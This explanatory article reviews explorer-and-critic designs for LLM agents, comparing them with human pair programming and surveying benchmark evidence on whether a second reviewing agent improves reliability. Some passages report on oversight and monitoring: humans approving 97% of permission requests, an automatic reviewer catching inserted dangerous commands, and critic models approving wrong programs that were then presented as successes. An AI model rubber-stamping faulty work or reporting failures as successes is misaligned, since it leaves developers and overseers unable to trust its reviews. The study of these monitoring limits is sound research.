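# Explorer and Critic Agent Pairs: Pair Programming as a Model for LLM Agents, and Whether a Second Agent Improves Reliability

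## What an explorer and critic pair is, and why long tasks invite one

An explorer and critic pair is a system in which two large language model (LLM) agents share one task. The explorer handles all interaction with the outside world, such as searching, opening pages, running commands, and editing files. The critic reads the explorer's work, keeps the notes, comments when something looks wrong, and decides whether to continue the search. Designers often justify the arrangement by comparing it to pair programming, in which two programmers share one computer and one (the driver) types while the other (the navigator) reviews.

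### The agent and the loop

A language model turns text into text. Engineers make it an agent by giving it tools, such as web search or a command line, and wrapping it in a program called a harness. When the model's output contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on agent memory, defines a single agent turn as this cycle of generation, tool execution and context extension. In the prototype agent of *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), the cycle repeats until the model itself judges the task complete. The sequence of actions and results is called the agent's trajectory. A long trajectory can outgrow the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can read at once.

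Most of the code in such a system belongs to the harness. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that classified 98.4% of the codebase as harness and 1.6% as decision logic. Adding a critic therefore mostly means changing the harness to make one more model call, with different instructions and a different selection of text.

In a two-agent loop, the explorer takes an action and the harness returns the result. The critic reads both and updates the working record, a set of notes on findings, open questions and failed attempts kept outside the explorer's context. It then either sends the explorer a comment or stays silent, and returns a verdict of continue or stop. Few real systems include all of these parts. In *WebWalker*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a pair that answers questions from pages deep inside websites. The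 explorer can only follow links and cannot give an answer. After each click, the critic uses one prompt to extract anything useful from the page and another to judge whether the accumulated notes are enough to answer the question. If they are, it writes the answer and the run ends. Otherwise, the run ends after 15 steps. The paper describes no comments from the critic to the explorer. In *Nomad* (2026), a system that looks for new insights in data, a lone explorer decides when to stop, within a limit on turns.

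Suppose one of the last 48 changes to an online shop's code made its checkout totals wrong. The explorer tests the version after change 24, and the totals are right. The critic notes "24 works", sends no comment and returns "continue". The explorer then tests the version after change 36, but the test crashes because a software package is missing. The explorer mistakes the crash for the checkout fault. If nobody steps in, it will search changes 25 to 36, every further test will pass, and it will wrongly blame change 36.

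But the critic has read the same output. It records "36 untested" and tells the explorer to install the package and run the test again, and this time the test passes. Four more tests narrow the fault to change 41, which the explorer proposes as the answer. The critic returns "continue" once more and asks the explorer to undo change 41 in today's code. The totals are then correct, and the critic stops the run.

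### One design, many names

No single paper appears to have coined the names. *See and Remember* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits WebWalker with introducing the "dual-agent (Explorer-Critic) architecture", but similar pairs existed earlier under other labels. In *Exploration with Principles for Diverse AI Supervision* (2023), one language model, the actor, generated problems and answers while a critic judged whether they were new and correct. *MALADE* (Choi, Palumbo and colleagues, 2024) is a system that finds drug side effects in official drug labels. Each of its three working agents has its own critic, which sends back objections until it approves the answer. *A Pair Programming Framework for Code Generation via Multi-Plan Exploration* (2024) took the names Navigator and Driver from pair programming. *AUTO-Explorer* (2025) collects data by clicking through software interfaces,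 and its critic module decides when to stop.

The labels can be misleading because papers use the same one for different roles. The survey *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts two-agent systems into planner with executor and coder with reviewer. Its planner is the second agent, since it directs and leaves the acting to the executor. In *LLM-Cave* (2025), where models play a game of moving through a cave, the planner is the first agent. It proposes each move, and a critic can replace the move before the game carries it out. Whatever its label, an agent is a critic if its job is to read another agent's work and comment, record or decide.

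The word "critic" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward. There, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward to expect, producing a number that is used in training to adjust the actor. This critic doesn't write comments or keep notes. *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) also uses "explorer" differently, for a neural network that contains both an actor layer and a critic layer. A separate network, the discriminator, ends the search once its confidence passes a threshold. Choi and colleagues liken their own pairs to actor-critic methods, but the similarity is in how the work is divided.

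Debate also differs from an explorer and critic pair, because its participants hold equal positions. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, describes groups of critics that assess a proposal independently and may disagree, so the system needs a way to resolve conflicts. In an explorer and critic pair, only one agent acts, and the designer decides in advance whose verdict ends the run.

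A critic also differs from a judge that scores finished work. WebWalker has both. Its critic works during the run without an answer key, while a separate GPT-4 evaluator compares each final answer with the known correct one after the run, too late to affect the result. The distinction is less clear in some designs. The data-science survey mentions one system whose reviewer checks every step and another whose reviewer comes in only at the end.

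### Why length matters

The main argument for a critic is that small error rates compound over long tasks. If a task has *n* steps that must all go right, and each step goes wrong with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an error rate of 1%, a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. A critic that repairs a share *c* of the errors before they do harm, and does no damage itself, raises the probability of success to (1 − (1 − *c*)*p*)^*n*. If it repairs half the errors, the 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.995^100, or about 61%.

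| Steps | Success without a critic | Success if a critic repairs half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 50 | 60% | 78% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% |
| 200 | 13% | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% |

The critic raises the success rate by five percentage points on a ten-step task, which may not justify the extra model calls, and by 24 points on a hundred-step task. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can finish with the same chance of success, as the two 37% entries show. Even with the critic, the agent fails more than nine times in ten on a 500-step task.

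All of this rests on assumptions that need to be tested against evidence. The most delicate is that the critic does no harm. At these rates, if the critic talks the explorer out of about one sound step in 200, the entire gain is lost.

It is plausible that a critic could repair half the errors. In the 2023 actor and critic study, a check of 100 critiques found 20 wrong answers from the actor. The critic recognised 13 of them and offered corrections for 10. But those were single problems, where the critic had only one answer to check and no long history to read. Frequent objections also don't necessarily mean many repairs. In MALADE, Choi and colleagues found that the critic sent back 44.5% of the answers from the agent that gives the final verdict on a class of drugs. Yet removing the critics left the F1 score, a measure of how accurate the final labels were, unchanged at 0.556. Only the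 confidence scores got worse. The area under the curve, which measures how well those scores separate real side effects from false ones, fell from 0.851 to 0.825.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that each unrepaired one is fatal. Real trajectories break both assumptions, in opposite directions. One error can lead to others. The crashed test in the shop example would have misdirected every test after it, and Wang and colleagues describe web agents that lose their place after a few pages and go round in loops. But an agent can also notice its own mistake when a later result makes no sense, and then 37% is too pessimistic. The critic's misses may not be independent of the explorer's errors either. LLM-Cave uses the same model in both roles, a set-up known as self-critique, and a model that misreads a result once may well misread it again.

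WebWalker offers a rough check on whether a pair helps more as tasks get longer. It compares the pair with ReAct, the standard single-agent loop that alternates reasoning and acting. With GPT-4o as the model, ReAct answered 54% of questions whose answer lay two levels down in a website, 45% at three levels and 30% at four. The pair scored 55%, 50% and 30%, so it had no advantage at the deepest level, where the arithmetic implies the largest gain. With a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, the pair did help at that level, raising accuracy from 15% to 23%. Neither result settles much about long tasks, since successful runs on the deepest questions averaged only about six clicks or fewer, and a critic that sends no comments cannot correct a wrong click.

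### Who watches the explorer

People who set a task for an agent seldom watch it work, though doing so could save the cost of a second agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and reviewed the result. They rarely followed the work in real time, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative. They did notice indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

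This is a reason to have a second agent do the watching, though a weaker one than it first appears. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the same company. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest they could skip the watching because a quick task is easy enough to check at the end. Still, the interviews suggest that longer runs need more attention. One developer reported that after 30 minutes or an hour an agent "starts doing random things", which would mean that the error rate rises with the length of the run instead of staying at 1%.

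When people do check each step, their attention fades. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, the company inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code. The reviewer is also closer to what *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) calls a guardrail agent, which blocks forbidden actions and contributes nothing to the task. A critic also has to notice problems such as a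 test that never ran, which takes a different skill from spotting a command that deletes a database.

According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something seems unusual. Noticing a problem may not be enough to correct it, however. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found that a straying agent did not get back on track even with the right context, and that the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. A critic's message could likewise fail to correct an explorer.

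## Pair programming between people: the claim and the evidence

In pair programming, the navigator reviews what the driver types, thinks of alternatives, looks things up and considers where the work is heading. The partners swap roles periodically and share ownership of the result, according to Williams, Kessler and colleagues (2000) in *Strengthening the Case for Pair Programming*.

In 1995 Jim Coplien published a short description of developing software in pairs. From 1996 Kent Beck, Ward Cunningham and Ron Jeffries built pairing into Extreme Programming (XP), a method for small and mid-sized teams whose requirements keep changing. XP requires programmers to write all production code in pairs. An Agile Alliance timeline traces the driver and navigator labels to a mailing-list post from 2000 or a little earlier, which used them to explain what pairs were already doing. By the time designers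 of LLM pairs borrowed the labels, researchers who had watched professional pairs doubted that the labels were accurate.

### Why two people might do better than one

Cockburn and Williams, in *The Costs and Benefits of Pair Programming*, give several reasons to expect pairing to help. A navigator reviews code as the driver types it, when mistakes are easiest to fix. Two people with different experience also propose conflicting plans, and settling the conflict makes them compare more options. When one partner gets stuck, the other can take over. Knowledge passes in both directions, even when one partner is less experienced. Jeffries recalled sitting down to teach one of his least experienced colleagues, who within minutes asked why he was doing what he was doing. The question was enough to make him see that he was on a bad track.

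Bryant, Romero and du Boulay, in *Pair Programming and the Mysterious Role of the Navigator*, discuss two psychological explanations. A partner may counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only evidence that fits what one already believes. Explaining a problem aloud may also improve the speaker's own understanding, whoever is listening, and some programmers report benefits from talking to a cardboard cut-out. Williams and colleagues add social pressure as an explanation. Their student pairs handed work in on time because neither partner wanted to let the other down.

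If pairing helps because the partner reviews the work, a second agent must be able to notice what the first one missed, whereas if it helps because the driver has to explain the work, a listener that contributes nothing would be enough. Most experiments compare pairs with individuals, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Quality, time and effort

Pairing can affect code quality, elapsed time and total effort, and it can improve one while worsening another. If a job takes one programmer ten hours and a pair six, the pair finishes four hours sooner but uses two more hours of labour.

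In an early experiment in 1998, John Nosek gave 15 experienced programmers up to 45 minutes to solve a hard problem from their own organisation. Five worked alone and ten in pairs, and the pairs produced better code. It is unclear how much time they saved. Williams and colleagues report that the pairs finished 40% faster and used 60% more total time, but these figures conflict, because a pair that takes 40% less time than one programmer uses only 20% more total time.

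Their own experiment, at the University of Utah in 1999, had 41 students, 13 working alone and 28 in pairs. Over six weeks and four assignments, individuals passed an average of 75% of the automated tests and pairs passed 89%. The pairs used 60% more labour than individuals on the first assignment, but later as little as 15% more. The two groups had similar grades, but everyone in the paired group had expressed interest in pairing, and Bryant and colleagues note that this could have skewed the result. The pairs also got more practice, since they received extra assignments to equalise the workload.

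The largest trial was less favourable. For *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise* (2007), Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues hired 295 professional Java consultants for a day each. Of these, 99 worked alone and the rest worked in 98 pairs. According to Arisholm's teaching slides, *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design*, everyone made four successive changes to one of two versions of a coffee machine's software. The simpler version put most of the control in one place, and the more complex one spread it over many small parts. The slides also give the results by skill level, with partners matched by level.

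| Pairs compared with individuals | Elapsed time | Total effort | Share of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All consultants | −8% | +84% | +7% |
| Simpler version | −20% | +60% | −16% |
| Complex version | +6% | +112% | +48% |
| Juniors, complex version | +6% | +112% | +149% |
| Intermediates, complex version | −16% | +68% | +92% |
| Seniors, complex version | +8% | +115% | −2% |

The overall differences in time and correctness were not statistically significant, nor was the drop in correctness on the simpler version. The increase in effort was statistically significant, as was the 48% gain in correctness on the complex version, which came mainly from juniors. All these percentages are relative, so a rise from 40% to 59% correct would be a gain of about 48%.

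The researchers did not randomly assign the consultants to work alone or in pairs. The individuals did their tasks in 2001 and 2002, and the pairs did theirs in 2004 and 2005. Everyone took the same test at the start, which let the researchers adjust for skill, but not for everything else that might have changed in three years.

*The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dyba and colleagues, 2009), a meta-analysis of the published experiments, found a small improvement in quality, a medium reduction in elapsed time and a medium increase in effort. Results varied widely between studies, and there were signs of publication bias (studies with unwelcome results were less likely to be published), so the small gain in quality may be an overestimate. Three of the four meta-analysts had also worked on the consultants' trial. Lemos, Silveira and colleagues (2024) again concluded from an experiment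 that the benefits may depend on the programmer's experience and the kind of function being written.

Whether a small gain in quality is worth the labour depends on how long defects take to fix. In an example from Cockburn and Williams, individuals write 50,000 lines in 1,000 hours and leave 1,500 defects, while pairs take 1,150 hours and leave 1,275. The pairs save time overall if each of the 225 avoided defects would have taken more than 40 minutes to fix. Cockburn and Williams cite estimates of 4 to 16 hours for a defect found in system testing, so pairing appears to save time. With the 84% extra effort of the consultants' trial, the threshold for the same 225 defects rises to about 3.7 hours each, and if pairing avoids no defects, the extra hours save no repair time.

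### Tougher comparisons

A pair has twice the staff of an individual, so outperforming one individual is weak evidence for pairing. Müller's *Should we use Programmer Pairs or Single Developers for the next Project?* compares pairs with individuals whose code was reviewed, in two experiments with 38 students. Each solo programmer wrote the code without running it, gave it to an anonymous reviewer with a checklist, and only then tested it. Pairs and individuals both had to keep working until their program passed at least 95 of 100 acceptance tests. The reviewed individuals were 7% cheaper, a difference Müller considers too small to notice in practice. In these experiments, one review of the finished code helped about as much as a partner who was there throughout.

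*Are Two Heads Better than One for Software Development?* instead compared students working in real pairs with nominal pairs, formed by randomly matching students who had worked alone. On both easy and hard tasks, real pairs did better than the weaker member of a nominal pair and about as well as the stronger one. Performing about as well as the stronger programmer is still useful when nobody can tell in advance who that is and no test can pick the better program afterwards.

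Most of these tasks took only hours. A study by Vanhanen and Lassenius of Helsinki University of Technology is a closer match for long agent runs. Three teams of pairs and two teams of solo programmers each carried out the same 400-hour project. The pairs needed considerably more effort than the solo programmers on the first tasks and about the same afterwards, so they were less productive overall. They had no advantage on more complex tasks. They wrote code with fewer defects but tested the whole system less carefully, and delivered more defects. They may have relied too much on the review that took place during coding. Five teams are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that having a second person review the code can make people skip other checks.

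### What pairs do at the keyboard

Bryant and colleagues recorded 24 hours of conversation between experienced pairs at four companies and sorted nearly 15,000 sentences by level of detail, from spelling to the business problem. Drivers and navigators had much the same pattern, and both talked mostly about blocks of code. This counts against the idea that navigators think strategically, since they would then talk more than drivers about the overall structure or the business problem. There was also little support for the idea that navigators proofread, because only about 2% of the talk was about spelling and syntax, and 47% of that came from the driver. Bryant and colleagues suggest that a pair is more like a tag team, in which either partner can take over when the other is overloaded.

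This evidence against the navigator acting as a reviewer is weaker than it appears. A navigator who says "that condition is backwards" is reviewing, but the remark would not count as one about spelling or syntax. The researchers also had to set aside 57% of the sentences because they fitted no level of detail, and a recording cannot capture what a navigator checks in silence.

Chong and Hurlbutt reached a similar conclusion in *The Social Dynamics of Pair Programming* after observing pairs at two start-ups over four months. Partners of equal expertise raised strategic questions at about the same rate, whoever was typing. When one partner knew much more, that person dominated even without the keyboard, and the other could become passive.

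When the partners were equals, the person typing made the final decision. In one debugging session, the navigator told the driver to skip to the next breakpoint, but the driver declined and continued line by line. A partner's attention also depended on whether they might take over the typing. One programmer, whose team normally gave each partner a keyboard, tried sharing a single keyboard and found himself drinking coffee while his partner did the work.

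### How far the analogy holds for two models

The benefit of a fresh reading could carry over well to LLM agents. Once an explorer has made a wrong assumption, the assumption stays in its context and influences what it does next. A critic can start with an empty context and read only the task and the raw results, whereas a human navigator has usually heard the driver's reasoning and may have agreed with it. In the online shop example, the critic caught the mistake because it read the output of the crashed test. If it had read only the explorer's conclusion that change 36 was faulty, it would probably have agreed. The benefit therefore depends on what the harness passes to the critic.

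Separate attention could also help agents, though for a different reason. A human driver has to type while keeping the plan in mind. An explorer doesn't have that problem, but its context fills up with web pages and command output, and a critic can work from a shorter selection. However, the human studies give little support for a fixed split between planning and doing. Frameworks that give the plan to a Navigator model and the code to a Driver model follow the textbook description of pairing, but the pairs in the studies did not work that way. The split may still work for models, but showing that would require evidence from models.

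Different knowledge is harder to reproduce with LLM agents. Two people have different work experience, while two copies of one model have had the same training and may share the same blind spots. Partners of equal skill can still benefit from pairing, since the juniors in the consultants' trial worked with other juniors and gained the most, but even two juniors know different things.

Paired models mostly don't learn from each other, because their weights do not change during a run and anything they learn has to go into their notes. In Utah, the overhead of pairing fell as the partners got used to each other. A pair of models avoids the awkward first assignment, but its overhead has no reason to fall with practice, so the 15% figure is a poor guide to it.

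The social pressure that the Utah students described has no obvious counterpart in a model, but a harness can reproduce the demand for an explanation by requiring the explorer to justify each action before taking it. If the benefit comes from explaining, though, the explorer could get it without a critic.

A human navigator reads while the driver types, but in a simple two-agent loop the explorer waits for the critic. The critic therefore saves elapsed time only if the wasted steps it prevents would have taken longer than its own calls.

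### What the analogy predicts

If LLM pairs behave like human ones, experiments on them should show the following.

1. The critic helps most when the explorer often fails alone. A strong explorer leaves few failures to rescue and many successes to spoil, so the gain should shrink and may become a loss. Equal gains for weak and strong explorers would count against the analogy.
2. A critic that reads every step adds far more than 15% to the cost, and the run takes longer unless the critic cuts short a wasted search.
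3. A single explorer with one review at the end comes close to the pair at the same cost, and so does the better of two independent attempts. The pair should pull ahead mainly when an early mistake would waste the rest of the run, or when no test can pick the better attempt.
4. Advice changes less than authority, because the explorer has the keyboard. A critic that can block an action or end the run should have more effect, for good or ill, than one that can only comment.
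5. If the critic's approval replaces testing, more errors reach the final result, even when the critic catches many along the way.

The human studies do not suggest that the gain from pairing grows with the length of the task. It should grow if errors compound, but the only long project among these studies, which took 400 hours, suggests the opposite. Evidence for using a critic on long tasks therefore has to come from experiments on agents.

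## Pair programming copied into code-writing models

The first attempts to apply pair programming to language models used short coding problems. In *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had one copy of GPT-3.5 write programs as the driver while another read them as the observer. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems, the pair solved 57.4%, against 45.1% for a lone coder. A team of three (an analyst to plan, a coder, and a tester to read the code for faults) solved 63.5%.

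The models in that comparison saw only a written description of each problem. When Dong and colleagues also showed the lone model the function's signature and some examples of its use, it solved 57.3%, so the fuller prompt helped about as much as adding a second agent. The lone model's score fell to 55.5% when it was asked to keep improving its own code for up to ten rounds, while the team of three solved 74.4% with the same prompt.

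Two later systems are both called PairCoder, and each team describes its own as the first of its kind. In the 2024 system, from *A Pair Programming Framework for Code Generation via Multi-Plan Exploration* by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, the Navigator plans and a set of tests determines when the program is good enough. In the 2026 system, by an unrelated team, the Navigator reviews the code and decides when it is good enough. In both, the Driver writes the code and so comes closest to the explorer, while the Navigator comes closest to the critic. The match is looser in the 2024 system, where the Navigator also explores by proposing several plans and choosing among them.

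### Several plans, one set of tests

Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop models from endlessly repairing a program whose plan is wrong. In one of their problems, the program must find the fewest insertions that leave no number in a list larger than its position. In the list 1, 3, 4, the 3 and the 4 each exceed their position by one. A program that adds up the excesses answers two, but the right answer is one, because inserting a 2 after the 1 moves both later numbers up one position. A model that has started adding up excesses tends to look for an arithmetic mistake, when it should switch to taking the largest excess.

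Their system works as follows.

1. The Navigator reads the problem, notes unusual inputs and explains the visible tests.
2. It writes 15 plans. The harness groups them into three clusters by similarity of meaning and keeps the most typical plan from each, so that the three survivors differ in approach.
3. The Navigator picks the plan it judges most likely to be correct, preferring a slow, simple method to a clever one.
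4. The Driver writes the program and runs it on the visible tests. If it passes them all, the run ends.
5. If it fails, the harness checks whether the same program or the same error has already occurred under this plan. If so, it drops the plan, clears the record and goes back to step 3.
6. Otherwise the Navigator reads the program and the error and writes repair instructions, and the Driver tries again, up to ten programs in all.

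This Navigator controls less than its name suggests. Test results determine when the process stops, and a mechanical check for repetition determines when the plan changes. Only that check uses the working record. When the Navigator writes repair instructions, its prompt contains the latest program and error but none of the earlier ones.

Zhang and colleagues compared the system with other methods on HumanEval, MBPP (another set of short Python problems) and CodeContest (competition problems). The scores below are for GPT-3.5 and give the percentage of problems where the final program passed every hidden test.

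| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one attempt | 67.7 | 66.8 | 6.1 |
| One model, up to ten attempts until the visible tests pass | 75.6 | 72.8 | 9.1 |
| Self-debugging: one model explains and repairs its own code | 78.0 | 72.8 | 11.5 |
| INTERVENOR: one role diagnoses, another repairs | 77.4 | 73.4 | 9.1 |
| PairCoder without repairs | 74.4 | 72.2 | 9.7 |
| PairCoder without a change of plan | 81.1 | 76.2 | 10.9 |
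| PairCoder in full | 87.8 | 80.6 | 15.2 |

Of the 20 points that PairCoder gains on HumanEval, 8 come from retrying until the visible tests pass, with no critic. Retrying also accounts for 6 of the 14 points gained on MBPP and 3 of the 9 on CodeContest. Splitting the work between two roles seems to add little by itself, since neither INTERVENOR, which has two roles, nor Self-debugging, which has one, is consistently better than the other. Without the ability to change plans, PairCoder beats Self-debugging by about three points on the easier HumanEval and MBPP and falls slightly behind it on CodeContest.

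Most of PairCoder's remaining advantage comes from having other plans to turn to. A single agent could also keep three plans and move to the next when it starts repeating itself, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one. They also did not test the pair without its record, but the record only triggers a change of plan, so removing it would leave a system that always repairs, which is the second-last row of the table. The ablation therefore shows that changing plans helps, but not that repetition is the right signal for changing them. On HumanEval, the pair moved to its second plan after 3.8 programs on average, and a fixed limit of four programs per plan might have done as well.

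With GPT-4 the gain on HumanEval was smaller, from 84.8% to 93.9%. This fits the prediction from human pairs that stronger programmers benefit less, but only because GPT-4 left fewer failures to repair. The system removed a net 60% or so of the failures with either model. On CodeContest it removed under 10%, although the relative improvement, from 10 problems solved alone to 25 with the pair, looks like the most impressive result in the paper.

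PairCoder used about 6,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per HumanEval problem, five times as many as the lone model with retries. On CodeContest it used about 24,000 per problem, two and a half times as many as the lone model. Self-debugging used more tokens than PairCoder on all three sets.

### A reviewer that can take the keyboard

*PairCoder* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the planning stage. The Driver writes a program, and the Navigator reads it together with the task and the earlier attempts, then either asks for a revision or ends the run by declaring that there is no error. As Chen and colleagues define it, the review does not use test results, so their system is a purer test of one model's judgment of another's code.

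When repeated rejections show that the pair is stuck, the two models swap roles. Human pairs swap to keep both partners engaged and to relieve the driver, according to *Is AI the better programming partner?* (2023). Models do not get tired or bored, so they swap to let a different model write the program.

All 13 models in the study solved more HumanEval problems when paired with a copy of themselves than alone. Gains ranged from 1.1 percentage points for CodeGen2.5-7B to 11.9 for ChatGLM Pro. GPT-4 rose from 86.6% to 91.0%, about seven more problems. Chen and colleagues averaged nine runs of each same-model pair after removing outliers, so gains of one or two points deserve little weight.

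Mixed pairs varied far more. The table shows four of the models as Driver, with three kinds of Navigator.

| First Driver | Alone | Navigator: GPT-4 | Navigator: a copy of itself | Navigator: minimax-abab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 85.7 |
| WizardCoder-34B | 72.0 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.5 | 90.0 | 81.2 | 48.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 37.8 | 88.3 | 39.9 | 20.4 |

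Minimax-abab solved only 9.8% of the problems alone, and as Navigator it lowered the score of all four Drivers. GPT-3.5's score fell by 21 points, so the pair failed at least three in ten of the problems GPT-3.5 could solve alone. GPT-4 had the opposite effect as Navigator, and CodeLlama-7B paired with it did slightly better than GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 probably wrote many of the accepted programs itself, since it would have become the Driver after two rejections, and good comments alone are unlikely to have improved such a weak programmer so much. Chen and colleagues do not report which model wrote the accepted programs.

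Their test of the swap supports the same conclusion. They varied how many rejections triggered a swap, and two in a row worked best. With a threshold of ten, accuracy was close to that of a single model. If that holds generally, review without a swap added almost nothing, and the benefit came from having a second author, much as Bryant and colleagues found human pairs working as a tag team. But the evidence is only one graph, without a condition in which the models never swapped. It also doesn't explain the results for same-model pairs, since two copies of GPT-3.5 that read the same history should gain little from trading places.

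The sample conversations in the paper's appendix give reason to doubt the Navigator's reviews. In one, a function must calculate how many carrots a rabbit has eaten. The Navigator complains of an extra bracket that is not there, the Driver returns the same code, and the Navigator approves it. For a rabbit that has eaten 2 carrots, wants 11 more and finds only 5, the program returns 18 instead of 7. Another approved program wrongly outputs that 1 is not a power of 4. The appendix presents both as successes, yet each program fails an example in its task description. Running those examples would have exposed both errors without a second model.

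PairCoder used 500 to 900 tokens per problem, compared with 100 to 300 for a single model and 1,000 to 2,100 for larger teams of agents. With GPT-3.5 it used 832, 40% fewer than the three-role team of Dong and colleagues and 33% fewer than AgentCoder, another multi-agent system. However, it used about four times as many tokens as a single attempt by one model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PairCoder also takes longer, but give no times in seconds.

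### Whether the roles hold

Both PairCoders end their runs after a few rounds. In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) let two models talk for up to 10,000 rounds to see what would happen to their roles. A Designer made suggestions and a Programmer wrote C code for the task "write a mathematical game of Fibonacci". They tested 12 pairings of open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

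Of the 12 pairings, only one, two copies of DeepSeek-R1, began with a correct program and kept it to the end. Three others began with a correct program but lost it after 3, 21 and 69 rounds. The remaining eight never produced one. Eight of the 12 pairings, including the successful one, started repeating themselves.

In six pairings, the models roughly kept to their roles, although the Designer often wrote code as well. In four, both models designed, coded and tested without a clear division. In the last two, the Designer and Programmer swapped roles after a few rounds without being told to. Keeping to the roles did not guarantee a correct result. Two copies of Qwen3 kept to theirs and wrote C code that always compiled but never produced the game, while the successful DeepSeek-R1 pair mixed its roles freely.

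Whenever a pairing had a correct program, the Programmer had supplied it, and the Designer started most cases of drift by raising a related topic. The set-up made harm likely, so these results are weak evidence that a second agent does harm in general. The Designer was told to make suggestions and had no way to approve the work, and nothing ended the run when the program was right. Basu and colleagues also used a single open-ended task, and they admit that judging its correctness is partly subjective. The study does establish that labels such as Designer and Programmer, given once in a prompt, do not keep two models in their roles over a long conversation.

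### What the tests contribute

A critic that only reads code can be wrong about what the code does, but running the code shows its actual behavior. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) separates three functions in code-writing systems: planning, critique, and repair guided by running the program. None of them requires a second agent. In SWE-agent, a single-agent system, an automatic error checker critiques each file edit, and a script that reproduces the bug guides the repair.

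Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PairCoder++*, offer the clearest evidence that this kind of feedback matters. They extended their pair to programs that produce charts, 3D scenes and hardware designs, and this time the Navigator saw error messages, the results of running the program, and a picture of the output beside the target. Across 17 benchmarks and seven models, the pair improved results on nearly every task whose output a tool could check. The share of Blender (3D graphics) scripts that ran successfully rose from 0.20 to 0.78. Where the tools gave only weak evidence, the pair tied with a single model or did slightly worse. The pair cost about seven times as much as the single model. The single model wrote its program in one pass without seeing any tool output, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain would remain if one model read the error messages itself.

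Dong and colleagues found a smaller effect. They added a compiler to their team of three and ran the examples from each HumanEval problem. The score rose from 63.5% to 64.6%, but fell from 51.9% to 50.0% on a version of the benchmark with more hidden tests. A tester that reads the code may already catch most of the errors that two or three simple examples can reveal.

A wrong program can also pass the visible tests. In the 2024 PairCoder, 8% of the HumanEval programs that passed the visible tests failed the hidden ones. The figure was 14% on MBPP, even though the visible test there was one of the hidden tests, and 10 out of 35 programs on CodeContest. On a version of HumanEval with about 764 hidden tests per problem, the pair's score dropped from 87.8% to 77.4%. *ExecCritic* (2026) cites audits that found the same weakness in tests for larger software projects, and warns that tests written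 by agents may run the code without checking much about the result. A critic could help by asking which cases the tests leave out, but neither PairCoder has the Navigator do this once the tests have passed.

Tests and critics can also correct each other. A test often reduces a whole program to one pass or fail, as Cao and He (2026) point out in *ExecuCritic*, and that result gives little indication of where the fault lies. A critic can supply the diagnosis, but designers usually prompt their critics without checking them against what happens when the code runs. Cao and He train a coder and a critic together. The critic predicts whether a program will pass and gives a short diagnosis, which the coder uses only when the prediction matches the test results. On eight benchmarks, this worked better than critics that had only a prompt.

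A developer who relies on an unchecked Navigator has to trust a second model as well as the first. This concern is pressing in designs such as *Pair*, an experiment that runs two sessions of a coding agent and has the Navigator approve every file edit. Ayon (2026), in *From Helpful to Trustworthy*, asks whether the developer is then "trading one auditability problem for another". He proposes forbidding free-form verdicts and requiring the Navigator to write a formal specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. A separate verifier would then either prove that the program meets the specification or return an input for which it does not. The developer would only have to confirm that the specification matches what they intended.

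This is a research plan, with no results yet for the pair. Ayon reports on two earlier systems that write specifications for Java programs. The verifier accepted one system's specifications for 67 of 72 programs and the other's for 109 of 120, but their average completeness scores were only 69% and 79%. Incorrect code can satisfy an incomplete specification, just as it can pass an incomplete set of tests. For example, if the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list will satisfy it. Reading a specification closely enough to notice such a gap may be as hard as reviewing the code.

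### Short problems, and few left to solve

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that HumanEval and MBPP mostly ask for a single function of under 20 lines. The whole program fits into one prompt, a critic has little history to keep, and a failed attempt uses only a few hundred tokens. This makes the benchmarks a poor test of the argument that errors compound over long tasks. They also suit retrying unusually well, because each problem comes with examples that can be run in seconds.

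When no one supplies tests, the model must write its own, with mixed results. Reflexion, a single-agent method that repairs code using tests it generates, scored 69.6% on HumanEval with GPT-3.5 in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, barely above a single attempt. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to incorrect tests, which led the model to reject good code. With DeepSeek-Coder, Reflexion scored 82.0% and beat Self-debugging, which had the supplied tests.

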